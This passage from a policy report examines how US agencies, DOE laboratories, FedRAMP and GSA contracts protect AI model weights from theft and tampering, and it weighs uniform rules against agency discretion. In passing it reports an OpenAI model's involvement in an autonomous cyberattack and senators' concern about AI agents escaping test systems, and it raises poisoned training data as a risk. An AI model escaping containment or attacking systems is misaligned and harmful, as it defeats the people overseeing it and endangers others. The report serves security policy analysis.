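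Tampering will still matter once the weights of Genesis-Science-1 are public, though theft hardly will. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* says that laboratories may want to keep one version of a model for years, and that open weights do not remove the need for permissions, audit logs and sealed-off test areas. It also says the model will not get "blanket access to DOE systems".

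Poisoned training data is a harder problem. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) invited universities, companies and others to contribute scientific text and code. Applications closed on 14 August, and successful applicants had to deliver their data by 28 August. The five published review criteria include scientific fit, rights to the material and technical integration, but no separate check for malicious content. Reviewers may look for it under another criterion, but two weeks is very little time to select contributors and inspect what may be large collections. An attacker would have good reason to target a model that many laboratories might run for years.

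### Orders that bind through contracts

The department's orders apply directly to its own staff. They bind the companies that run its laboratories through their contracts. A standard clause requires each contractor to follow the directives on an attached list. A new order on model weights would therefore bind Triad National Security, which manages Los Alamos, once an official added it to Triad's list. The official must let Triad assess the effect on cost and schedule before adding the order, but does not need the company's consent.

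The department's main cybersecurity order, Order 205.1, is largely risk-based. It builds on NIST's standards and has senior officials decide how to manage the risks in the parts of the department they oversee. The weapons laboratories, which the NNSA oversees, have further rules. By statute, the NNSA's staff and contractors take orders only from the NNSA's leadership and, through it, from the Secretary of Energy. The department's chief information officer therefore cannot simply instruct Los Alamos to encrypt its model weights. A single rule for all 17 laboratories would need the Secretary's backing or a matching directive from the NNSA.

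Contracts give the department stronger means of enforcement than CISA has over civilian agencies. It can cut a contractor's performance fee or choose another company when the contract ends. Congress also lets it fine contractors that break the rules on classified information. Its power to fine might not cover a commercial model whose weights contain no government secrets, so the department should make protecting the weights an explicit duty in the contract.

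### The security clause in the Genesis order

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires the Secretary of Energy to create a shared computing platform for training and running scientific models. Under section 3(b), the platform must meet security requirements that include "applicable classification, supply chain security, and Federal cybersecurity standards and best practices".

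The security clause mostly points to rules that already exist. The Energy Secretary could comply by rating each system under FIPS 199 and adopting the usual controls, without limiting the number of copies of a model or deciding which attackers the platform should withstand. Trump also set no deadline for the clause, although he set several for other tasks, including 270 days for a first demonstration of the platform.

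The order is more demanding of outsiders. Section 5(c) requires "uniform and stringent" cybersecurity standards for non-federal collaborators who use the mission's data, models or computers, along with the highest standards of vetting. This makes some sense, because a university or start-up may not already be subject to any federal security rules. But the order does not make clear whether a company that runs a laboratory counts as a collaborator. If it does not, a visiting researcher could face stricter conditions than the people who administer the computers.

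The Secretary must report to the President on the mission every year, starting in November 2026. The six required subjects include scientific results, partnerships and student researchers, but not security. The President could ask for a section on security without amending the order.

### What makes nuclear information secret

The Atomic Energy Act defines a category of secrets called Restricted Data. It covers data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, on the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy. Information stays in the category unless the government removes it.

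Ordinary government information becomes classified when an official decides that its disclosure would damage national security. Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act's category for nuclear secrets, is classified from its creation, even if nobody has reviewed or marked it. Read literally, the act covers a private citizen who works out a weapon design at home as well as a government physicist.

Access to Restricted Data generally requires a security clearance, granted after a background investigation, and a need to know the particular information for one's work, so a chemist at Los Alamos with a high clearance cannot read every weapon design. Anyone who gives Restricted Data to another person intending to harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for life.

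Under these rules, a laboratory that fine-tunes a model on weapon designs already has to protect the new weights as Restricted Data. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment it had set up with Amazon Web Services for Restricted Data up to the Secret level. The laboratories may therefore start running such models outside their own computer rooms.

The need-to-know rule is hard to apply to a model. If a laboratory fine-tuned one model on the files of two weapons programmes, a scientist cleared for only one programme could ask questions that drew out secrets from the other. The laboratory could train a separate model for each programme, but it would then have more models to guard. It would often do better to keep the secrets out of the weights and have a separate program supply only the documents that each user may read.

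### Harrigan's proposal for advanced AI

Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, wanted the Pentagon to look at these practices when it plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of fields. His amendment of 16 June 2026 to the fiscal year 2027 defence authorization bill would create an AGI preparedness initiative under the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

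The amendment would have the Department of Defense define which AI systems "would pose a grave national security threat if acquired or stolen by adversaries". In deciding how to limit the spread of these systems, the Defense Department would review and "potentially" draw on the Energy Department's practices for Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, a related category that mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. The Defense Department would also prepare strategies to protect model weights and the "core insights" behind advanced AI from foreign states.

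None of this would make a model secret or require anyone to get a clearance. But the reference to core insights is ambitious because it covers the ideas researchers use to build a model, not just the file that holds its weights. A company can secure its weights and still let its staff publish papers, but a rule on ideas would have to specify which papers they could publish, which would bring it much closer to the Atomic Energy Act.

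Harrigan also wanted the Department to assess a centralised, highly secure government project to develop AGI. The government could more easily require clearances and isolated buildings for such a project, since it would hire the people and own the site. The project would also put a lot of valuable information in one place.

House members submit amendments like this one to the Rules Committee, which chooses the ones that can go to a vote. The filing is therefore evidence of Harrigan's interest, not of wider support in Congress.

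### How well the nuclear rules would fit

| Nuclear practice | Possible rule for model weights | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy from creation | Protection from the start of training | Nobody knows yet how capable the model will be |
| Clearances | Government vetting of everyone who can reach the weights | Delays, and the exclusion of many foreign researchers |
| Need to know | Text-only access for most users | Some research needs the weights themselves |
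| Criminal penalties | A specific crime of passing on protected weights | Little effect on a foreign intelligence officer abroad |

The most obvious difference between a weapon design and a model is that a stolen model is easier to use. A country that steals a bomb design still has to make or obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes years and large factories. A thief who copies a model's weights, possibly within hours, has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Supporters of nuclear-style rules could fairly reply that this makes secrecy more important for weights. But it also makes secrecy nearly the only protection for them, whereas governments have always controlled nuclear materials as well as keeping designs secret.

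Requiring protection from the start of training is easier to justify than the table may suggest. If a developer waited for the final tests before protecting a model, somebody might already have copied it. A rule could require strong protection for any very large training run and relax it if the finished model proved harmless. This approach would cost more than classifying models one by one, but the extra cost would fall on the few organisations that can afford such runs.

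A more practical objection to clearances is that checking people may be difficult. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). A company with customers worldwide evidently could not check everybody's nationality at short notice. But that order restricted who could use the models, whereas a clearance rule limited to the people who can copy the weights would affect far fewer people and would not apply to customers.

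More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the administration to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones. If they are right, securing one company's weights may do little to stop a determined attacker. The government had a similar problem in 1979, when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It won a temporary ban but dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

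A secret can be worth keeping even when rivals know something similar. Several countries have nuclear weapons, and the United States still protects its designs because the details would help a newcomer. A leading AI model deserves protection for as long as it is clearly better than any model the public can download. That may be only a few months, so a rule for weights should include an expiry date or a regular review. Restricted Data, by contrast, stays secret until someone acts to release it.

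Open science is a third area of conflict, and the department is on both sides of it. Trump's order compares the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, yet the department plans to give away the mission's first open model. The Department of Energy (2026) has good reasons for this, since it wants researchers to be able to reproduce one another's work and adapt the model to their own fields. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026), on a company that will provide open-weight models to the laboratories, quotes a stronger claim that goes too far: "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model." Los Alamos uses o3, a closed model, for research on plutonium. But a laboratory that depends on a closed model may be unable to repeat an old result if the supplier withdraws the version it used.

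The laboratories have long done open and secret research side by side, and they could treat models the same way, releasing a general scientific model while keeping secret a version trained on weapon designs. This works if the danger comes from the added data, but not if the general model is itself dangerous, for example because it could help somebody make a biological weapon, since nobody can recall it after release. The Institute for Law & AI sees the Genesis order as a chance to modernise oversight of research that could be used for harm. For open models, the most useful reform would be a serious test of dangerous abilities before the department agrees to a release.

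### Strict rules in practice

The weapons laboratories have broken their own strict rules several times. In the 1990s a Los Alamos physicist with a clearance copied nuclear weapon simulation codes from the classified network to an open one, and then to portable tapes. Investigators did not discover the copying until 1999. He later pleaded guilty to one charge of mishandling information, and prosecutors dropped 58 others. Nobody proved that he had given the codes to a foreign country. The case is a close parallel for model weights because it involved large computer files and an insider who had passed background checks.

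In 2004, Los Alamos stopped much of its work after an inventory suggested that two classified disks were missing. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed and that the laboratory had only made labels for them. The stoppage lasted months and cost more than $100 million. An agency that keeps a register of model copies could face a similar false alarm. It should therefore record each copy when the copying software makes it, rather than when somebody prints a label or fills in a form.

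Two years later, police investigating an unrelated drug case found classified documents from Los Alamos in the home of a former contract worker. She had carried some of them out on a small portable drive. The department's inspector general found that the laboratory had left open computer ports through which people could move files off classified systems, and that it had applied some security policies inconsistently or not at all. The department fined the University of California $3 million. The university had managed the laboratory until that year.

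These incidents are not a fair sample of the laboratories' record, since years without a breach produce no investigations. The rules have probably prevented many losses that nobody can count. But the failures were similar in that the people involved had legitimate access, and the laboratory relied on them to follow procedures that its equipment did not enforce. This pattern supports protecting model weights with narrow interfaces and physical limits on copying, even where every employee has a clearance.

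Networks isolated from the internet still need ordinary maintenance. In *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Finley (2026) reported that the model found flaws in highly secure systems within hours during a test. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but an official told the Associated Press that finding the flaws did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. Nobody has said whether the test included the laboratories, but it would be rash to assume that their networks have no such flaws.

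The contracts can also leave gaps. In 2022 the GAO examined the NNSA and the seven contractors that ran its sites. The NNSA's directive required the contractors to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, but three of the seven did not believe their contracts made them responsible for it. If a laboratory hired another firm to maintain the servers that hold a model, that firm's staff might be able to reach the weights without the laboratory or the NNSA checking how the firm protected them.

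## FedRAMP and purchase terms for models hosted in commercial clouds

Many civilian agencies use AI models whose weights stay in the supplier's data centre, so an order from CISA or OMB to encrypt stored weights or limit copies would not affect those weights. All the agency can do is refuse to buy unless the supplier accepts certain conditions. Outside the Pentagon, which has its own purchasing rules, those conditions come mainly from FedRAMP and the purchase contract.

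### One assessment for every agency

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's shared purchasing, runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). According to FedRAMP's *Timeline*, Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022 as a "standardized, reusable approach" to assessing cloud services that process unclassified information. A company with 20 federal customers should therefore need one full assessment instead of 20.

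Congress made FedRAMP assessments reusable by requiring each agency, in the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, to presume that an assessment is adequate for its own authorization to operate. An official at each agency still has to sign the authorization, and the agency keeps its duties under FISMA. The agency can ask for additional security if its head finds a "demonstrable need" for it. In *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the programme's current rules, FedRAMP tells agencies not to add requirements without such a finding.

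The presumption saves much duplicate work, but it leaves a single agency with little say over security methods. Suppose the Department of Agriculture wanted its AI supplier to have two people approve every new copy of the weights. The Secretary would have to justify the demand, and the supplier would have to change its practice for all its customers to satisfy one. FedRAMP could require this once, as a condition of selling to any agency.

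### From written plans to measured results

Under FedRAMP's older route, called Rev5, a company adopts a low, moderate or high baseline of controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, and documents how it meets each one. An independent assessor checks the work. Most companies also needed an agency to sponsor them.

In late 2024, FedRAMP authorizations were taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two (FedRAMP, 2025). The programme had averaged fewer than 50 authorizations a year over the previous five years, and more than 75 services that agencies had already authorized were waiting for its review.

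GSA announced a new route, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. It relies mainly on measured outcomes, which FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators, whereas Rev5 relies mainly on written plans. This moves FedRAMP from a prescriptive rule towards a performance-based one. FedRAMP opened the route to all companies in the summer of 2026 and will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). FedRAMP also replaced the word "authorization" with "certification" and the old levels with four classes. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, counted the services that had passed by early November.

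| Class | Nearest old level | Services certified under 20x |
|---|---|---|
| A | None; a new entry level | Seven |
| B | Low | 12 from the pilot, including Google's Gemini for Government |
| C | Moderate | Perplexity under the full rules; OpenAI's ChatGPT and 13 others from the pilot |
| D | High | None |

Nearly 100 more products had started the process, some of them Anthropic's.

FedRAMP completed 144 authorizations in fiscal year 2025, about three times its earlier average, and cleared its backlog. The new 20x route contributed little to this, because its first pilot had produced only 12 authorizations by then. Perplexity's case is better evidence of speed. FedRAMP began accepting Class C applications under the full rules on 31 August 2026 and announced Perplexity's certification nine weeks later, though the company may have spent months preparing its evidence.

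Costs are harder to compare because companies hire their own assessors and the bills are private. In January 2026, FedRAMP consulted the public on reporting assessment costs, which suggests that it also lacked good figures.

The most serious criticism of the programme is that companies pay their own assessors. Dudley (2026) points out in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* that this creates a conflict of interest. She also describes FedRAMP as a tiny office that was an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Automated measurements should leave less to an assessor's judgement, and FedRAMP does not accept text from a generative model as a factual record of a system's state. But the company still collects the measurements, and FedRAMP's small staff has to notice if they are wrong.

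### The faster route for AI services

FedRAMP has twice prioritized AI services for review. In June 2024, under President Biden's order on AI, GSA began accepting requests for priority review of generative AI products. FedRAMP ended that scheme in January 2025, after President Trump revoked the order.

The second scheme began in August 2025 and covers chatbots meant for routine use by federal workers. FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria. The service needs business features such as central control of accounts, a place on GSA's main purchasing schedule, and either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. The company must be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance. It must guarantee that anything a model learns from a customer's data stays in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees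 to let it leave. ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list.

The last criterion protects a model trained on an agency's files, but none of the five covers the security of the supplier's main model. FedRAMP certifies a service, and the supplier can change the model inside it. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*), only weeks after one of them had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack.

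A more capable model may need stronger protection, but FedRAMP defines its classes by the assurance a service gives federal customers, not by what the model can do.

### What a certification covers

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a company to include in its assessment everything likely to handle "federal customer data" or to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. FedRAMP (2026) defines this data as whatever an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply. Neither the scope rule nor the definition mentions model weights, so readers must infer how the two apply to weights.

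The servers that run the model for an agency are clearly inside the FedRAMP boundary because they handle the agency's questions. The weights on those servers are probably inside too, because someone who altered them could make the model leak the agency's documents or give false answers about them. However, a thief who copied the weights of a general commercial model would learn nothing about any agency.

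| Weights | Are they federal customer data? | Must the supplier report a theft to FedRAMP? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's general model, on servers that agencies use | No | Only if agency data is probably affected too |
| A backup of that model on a separate research network | No, and probably outside the boundary | Probably not |
| A version the supplier fine-tuned on an agency's files | Unclear | Probably, because the weights may reveal the files |
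| A model the agency trained and uploaded to a certified cloud | Yes | Yes |

The right-hand column follows from FedRAMP's definition of a reportable incident, which is one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that companies no longer have to report an incident with only a "potential" effect. If a foreign intelligence service copied a supplier's most advanced model but touched no agency files, the supplier could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report the incident to FedRAMP.

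A certified supplier's weights still get some protection from the service's access controls and patching, but copies the supplier keeps elsewhere may not.

Whether an agency needs a certified service depends on how the agency uses it. According to FedRAMP, an employee who asks a public chatbot about public information is outside the program's scope. A coding assistant is in scope if it reads an agency's private code, but not if the code is already public.

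A system that only one agency uses is generally exempt from FedRAMP too, even on rented servers. An agency that installs an open-weight model in its own part of a commercial cloud therefore needs that cloud to be certified, but it has to protect the model itself through the ordinary NIST process. FedRAMP would probably cover the model if the agency offered it to other agencies as a shared service. FedRAMP announced a pilot for agency-provided services in November 2026.

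### OMB's memoranda on buying AI

Contracts can cover what FedRAMP leaves out, and OMB's first memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18, partly did this. OMB released it on 3 October 2024, according to Covington's *OMB Releases Requirements for Responsible AI Procurement by Federal Agencies* (2024). Friedman (2024) reported in *OMB artificial intelligence memo establishes security requirements for training, models* that the memorandum's procurement requirements included security measures for training logs and AI models.

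In April 2025, six months after issuing M-24-18, OMB replaced it with M-25-22, the companion to its memorandum on how agencies use AI. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* notes the new memorandum's emphasis on "American AI Systems", which are developed and produced in the United States. Buying these systems may keep a foreign government from controlling the supplier, but it does not set rules for how the supplier protects its model weights.

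### GSA's clause on AI

An OMB memorandum binds agencies, so its requirements must be written into contract terms to bind a company. GSA first attempted this in a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published on 6 March 2026. GSA intended the clause for the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products.

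GSA's draft AI clause followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic" over the company's contract terms, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes it. GSA wanted a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", and wanted contractors to disclose every AI system they used in performing a contract. Companies objected strongly to the draft's breadth and its ban on foreign AI, and GSA extended the comment period into April.

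GSA's second draft, in June, changed the title from safeguarding AI systems to safeguarding "data within" large language models, which accurately described its contents. According to PubKGroup, the main duties were to keep government data out of model training, restrict access to it, report incidents within 72 hours and manage the risk of foreign control. GSA dropped the sweeping licence, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains, and let contractors withhold trade secrets from the documents they had to supply. A supplier might use that exception to avoid describing how it protects its weights.

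The dispute over the June draft was largely about who in the supply chain should have duties. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, warned that the terms would reach developers and service providers that had no contract with the government. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC, 2026), who may not know that a contractor has downloaded their model. Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

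GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes how the clause differs from the drafts.

| Objection | Clause as issued |
|---|---|
| Duties reached the whole supply chain | They pass only to subcontractors that handle government data |
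| The scope was too wide | The clause normally covers AI that the government buys, and leaves out tools a contractor uses internally |
| Nobody could apply the required "unbiased AI principles" | Most references are gone, but suppliers must make reasonable efforts at accuracy, and the government may test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Contractors needed a phased start | Compulsory for new contracts from 19 October, about three weeks after publication |

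A GSA spokesperson said the agency had tried to "reduce duplicative compliance burdens" and make the clause more workable commercially. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the clause a significant improvement and a stronger basis for protecting government data. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, also saw many improvements but thought some terms could still keep technology companies out of the federal market.

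The clause is somewhat relevant to tampering, because a contractor must tell the government within seven days about any material change that makes a model's output substantially more biased or less truthful, or that weakens its safeguards. The government can also suspend use of a model at any time. But according to Will, the clause doesn't require the contractor to protect the weights from theft.

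Nvidia's principle is sensible for privacy, since a developer that never sees an agency's files cannot leak them, but it works badly for protecting model weights. A company that stores a backup of a supplier's model may never handle government data, so the clause would give it no duties, even though someone could steal the whole model from its servers.

### Where a duty to guard the weights could go

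GSA could add such a duty when it turns the clause into a formal rule, which will involve another round of public comment. A buyer can ask for almost any lawful term, so GSA would not have to show that a theft of weights endangers an agency's data. It could begin by requiring suppliers to report any theft within 72 hours, much as senators have proposed for defence contractors, and let suppliers choose their own protections.

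FedRAMP would be a better place to require the protections themselves, because it already has assessors and continuing checks. Its reliance on measurements would suit a requirement that a supplier report how many people and machines can read the weights file. The new Class D would be a natural place to try this, since FedRAMP was still consulting on the requirements for a pilot in October 2026. But the legal basis is weaker, because Congress created FedRAMP to assess services that process government information, and a supplier could fairly object that its own weights are not government information.

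A supplier that earns most of its money from private customers might also refuse to rebuild its data centres for the government, and agencies would then lose access to its models. But the long queue for certification suggests that many companies think federal business is worth some trouble.

Congress will have a reason to consider the question before 23 December 2027, when the sections of the U.S. Code that set out the presumption and OMB's role in FedRAMP expire. If Congress renews them, it could also require FedRAMP to assess the security of a supplier's model. If it lets them lapse, OMB could probably continue the programme by policy, as it did before 2022, but agencies would no longer have a statutory duty to accept one another's assessments.

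## Uniform requirements and agency discretion compared across the cases

Existing rules for agencies and their suppliers differ most in how precisely they specify a security method and how easily an agency can avoid using it.

| Case | Who must comply | How exactly it names the method | Deadline | Way out | Who checks | How well they complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISMA and NIST's standards | Civilian agencies | Exactly for encryption, loosely for most controls | Up to a year to adopt a new catalogue | Tailoring, or an official accepts the risk | Mostly the agency itself | Hard to count, since agencies adjust their own lists |
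| CISA's directives | Civilian agencies | Fairly exactly: patches and listed settings | Days to months | Deferral, or a case made to CISA | CISA, partly from agencies' reports | 88 of 102 missed the deadline for cloud settings |
| OMB's 2021 logging rule | Civilian agencies | Very exactly | Two years | Little, until OMB replaced the rule | OMB and GAO | 3 of 23 reached the top tier on time |
| Presidential memoranda of 2026 | Agencies with national security systems | No methods published yet | October 2026 for baseline practices | No order to adopt those practices | NSA, and OMB for civilian agencies | Not public |
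| FY2026 defense act | The Pentagon and its contractors | Loosely: it lists threats | June 2026 for the policy, none for the framework | Narrow tailoring | Largely the contractors themselves | Not public |
| Energy Department's laboratories | The companies that run them | Strictly for nuclear secrets, loosely otherwise | None for the Genesis platform's security | Officials may accept risk | The department and the NNSA | Several breaches by insiders |
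| FedRAMP | Cloud companies that sell to agencies | Listed controls, giving way to measured results | Before certification | A corrective plan, or not selling | Assessors whom the companies pay | Some agencies used uncertified services |

GAO could count the agencies that fell short on logging only because OMB had listed the records they had to keep. Nobody can produce a similar figure for most of FISMA, because each agency adjusts its own list of controls. Loose rules leave fewer visible failures whether or not the security is good, so the last column does not show that exact rules fail. Agencies also did fairly well with the simpler but equally definite requirement to install monitoring software.

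### Rules about plans, actions and results

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) offers a way to sort these rules by whether the government intervenes when an organisation plans, when it acts, or when its results appear. A prescriptive rule, which the paper calls technology-based, governs actions, and a performance-based rule governs results. A management-based rule governs planning. It requires the organisation to study its own hazards, write procedures to control them and check that they work, but lets it choose the procedures.

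In one of their examples, food safety, American meat inspectors relied heavily on looking at and smelling carcasses, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat plants to identify the points in their processing where they could control contamination, set a limit for each point and keep records. The department does not approve these plans in advance, but it can read the records and take samples. The NIST process under FISMA is largely management-based in this sense, as is OMB's new logging memorandum, which requires each agency to write a plan.

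Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice should depend on how cheaply the government can measure results, how similar the regulated organisations are to one another, and how much they change over time.

| | Results are cheap to measure | Results are costly to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations are alike and their technology is stable | Prescriptive or performance-based | Prescriptive |
| Organisations differ, or their technology changes quickly | Performance-based | Management-based |

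If organisations are alike, the government can pay once to find a good method and require it everywhere. If it can measure results cheaply, it can let each organisation find its own cheapest way to achieve them. When neither is true, a management-based rule is meant to use each organisation's knowledge of its own operations, which is far greater than the government's.

An organisation given discretion may have little reason to use its knowledge for the public's benefit. Massachusetts requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but does not require them to follow their plans. Similarly, an agency official can accept a known weakness in a system instead of fixing it.

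The theory is about private companies, which can raise prices or borrow to pay for better security, while an agency has to wait for Congress. But an agency that lost a model would resemble a company that released poisonous gas in that most of the damage would fall on other people.

There is much more theory than evidence about which kind of rule works best. Coglianese's later article, *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), advises governments to look closely at how they would enforce each alternative and to anticipate unintended consequences. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared security rules for American industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security field. They found no single best kind of rule, and several of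 the schemes they studied mixed different kinds. They could not say which produced the strongest security, because there is little public data on how secure the regulated companies are.

### Measuring a theft that nobody sees

A rule on model weights should prevent their theft, but an agency that has not noticed a theft would report the same thing as one that has had none.

Even if agencies detected every model theft, a decade without one would be weak evidence that an agency was careful, because such thefts should be rare. Suppose a careful agency has a 1 percent chance of having a model stolen in any year, and a careless agency has a 5 percent chance. The careful agency then has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a theft, but the careless one still has about a 60 percent chance.

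Coglianese and Lazer accept a substitute measure if it tracks the result closely. For instance, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into the process, without a detector in the chimney. For model weights, the obvious substitutes are the number of people who can read the file, the top speed of the outgoing connection, and whether hired attackers can copy the file. The attack test comes closest to measuring whether the weights can be stolen, but a team's failure to steal them in two weeks doesn't show that a foreign intelligence service would fail in a year. Measurements can also mislead. In the payment card industry, Mitch and colleagues found that some of the tools that check card companies' networks missed known flaws, and that companies with serious weaknesses still got certificates.

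Agencies are clearly not alike, since one may train a model on weapons data while another uses one to summarise letters from the public. The stability of the technology depends on the method. Confidential computing for AI chips is developing so fast that a rule written in 2024 would have either omitted it or required it too soon. Encrypted storage, separately held keys and two-person approval have changed much less, and they work on almost any equipment.

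This suggests using different kinds of rule for different methods. A prescriptive rule suits stable methods. Decisions such as how tightly to cap outgoing data or whether to isolate a network depend on the model and on the work people do with it. A management-based rule suits these better, provided someone outside the agency must approve the agency's plan. Mitch and colleagues warn that this kind of review is subjective and hard to carry out for many organisations. It should be manageable here, because few agencies are likely to need it.

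Flexible rules can go out of date too. The federal programme for high-risk chemical plants set 18 security objectives and let each plant choose how to meet them. But according to an audit that Mitch and colleagues cite, the Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing its cybersecurity guidance for the plants, and some plants no longer found it relevant. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023.

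### The case for uniform methods

When several agencies hold the same model, a thief needs only one copy and can choose where to get it. Suppose five agencies hold a model, and four of them each have a 2 percent chance of having it stolen in a given year, while the fifth has a 20 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is about 26 percent. Halving the risk at the other four agencies would reduce this only to about 23 percent, while bringing the fifth up to their standard would reduce it to under 10 percent. The real risk may be higher, because a thief would have reason to target the weakest agency first.

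The electricity industry had the same problem, since one utility that neglects its equipment can endanger the whole grid. According to Mitch and colleagues, the industry relied for years on voluntary standards that some companies did not fully follow. After the 2003 blackout, the largest the grid had suffered, Congress made the standards enforceable. An agency's efforts to guard its own copy of a model are likewise largely wasted if another agency is careless with the same weights.

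This argument strongly supports giving every copy of one model the same minimum protection. It does not apply across different models, because losing an office assistant model does not endanger the weights of an unreleased model on another network.

Another reason for exact rules is that many agencies lack the staff to design their own protection. American health privacy rules require doctors' practices and other providers to assess their own security risks, but the smaller ones struggled because they had no experts. By contrast, a security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for contractors with classified information were easier to understand and follow because they left little room for doubt. A small agency with one security specialist would probably welcome a short list of required methods.

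Exact rules are also easier to audit, which matters because organisations tend to overrate their own security. The Pentagon used to let contractors vouch for theirs. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found that some contractors had not even set up two-factor authentication. Health regulators also found security weaker than they had expected when they began auditing providers that had previously assessed themselves. These cases don't prove that agencies would mislead anyone about the security of model weights, but officials can easily overrate it in good faith.

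Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, are among those who want common standards. In a letter of 13 October 2026 to two senior White House advisers, they called for "technically grounded and measurable standards and risk management frameworks" (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They want NIST and its testing centre, CAISI, to produce standards for securing the places where people develop, train, test and internally use advanced AI. A government centre that tests unreleased models is such a place, although the senators were mainly worried about AI agents escaping from companies' test systems.

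The senators' letter supports a common measurable standard more clearly than a common list of methods. Such a standard can specify either a result or a method, and risk management frameworks usually leave many decisions to the organisations that use them.

Senators Cantwell and Rounds' other proposals would make a shared security minimum more urgent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* says they want the Energy Department, its laboratories and qualified outside organisations to test advanced models as well. If those testers received model weights, thieves could try to steal them from many more places.

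### The case for discretion

Russell Vought, OMB's director, has been the most influential defender of discretion. In January 2026 he withdrew two memoranda that had set common security requirements for software the government buys. He wrote in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) that there is "no universal, one-size-fits-all method" of making products secure, and that each agency head is ultimately responsible for what runs on the agency's network. Agencies previously had to apply NIST's guide to secure software development, but it became one of several documents they may use. Mayer Brown described this as a move from uniform requirements to a decentralised approach, with uncertain effects on agencies' security.

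It is reasonable to give discretion to the person responsible for a decision if that person also suffers when the decision is bad. An agency that buys faulty office software suffers the consequences itself, but most of the damage from a stolen model would fall on others. Vought was writing about purchased hardware and software in general, so his argument does not necessarily apply to model weights.

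A better argument against a uniform rule is that it can require protection in the wrong place. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building. A rule requiring a fence around the site would enclose an open campus, when a good lock on the building would protect the chemicals better. Agencies differ at least as much as chemical sites do. The extreme case is an agency with open-weight models, which need no secrecy at all.

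A costly or slow rule can also make people less safe if they avoid it. Mitch and colleagues note that FedRAMP's long waits led some agencies to use cloud services it had not certified. If a rule made it very slow to install an approved model, employees might send their documents to an unapproved one. And a long list of requirements can encourage officials to complete the list and stop thinking about what an attacker would do next.

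How an administration loosens a rule also matters, because an agency without its own plan gains little from discretion. Vought cancelled the old logging rule about three months before CISA published the guide that agencies needed for the new one, and an analyst quoted by CyberScoop questioned how much harm this gap might do.

Another disadvantage of uniform methods is that a single flaw can expose every agency at once. If every agency used the same device to hold its encryption keys, an attacker who found a flaw in that device could try it against all of them. The flaws that AI uncovered in PHP in October 2026 show how many systems a shared flaw can affect, although no rule required anyone to use PHP. Governments and companies took websites down to fix the flaws, according to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) on 17 November. The letter also cites an estimate that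 the problem could affect up to 70 percent of the world's websites.

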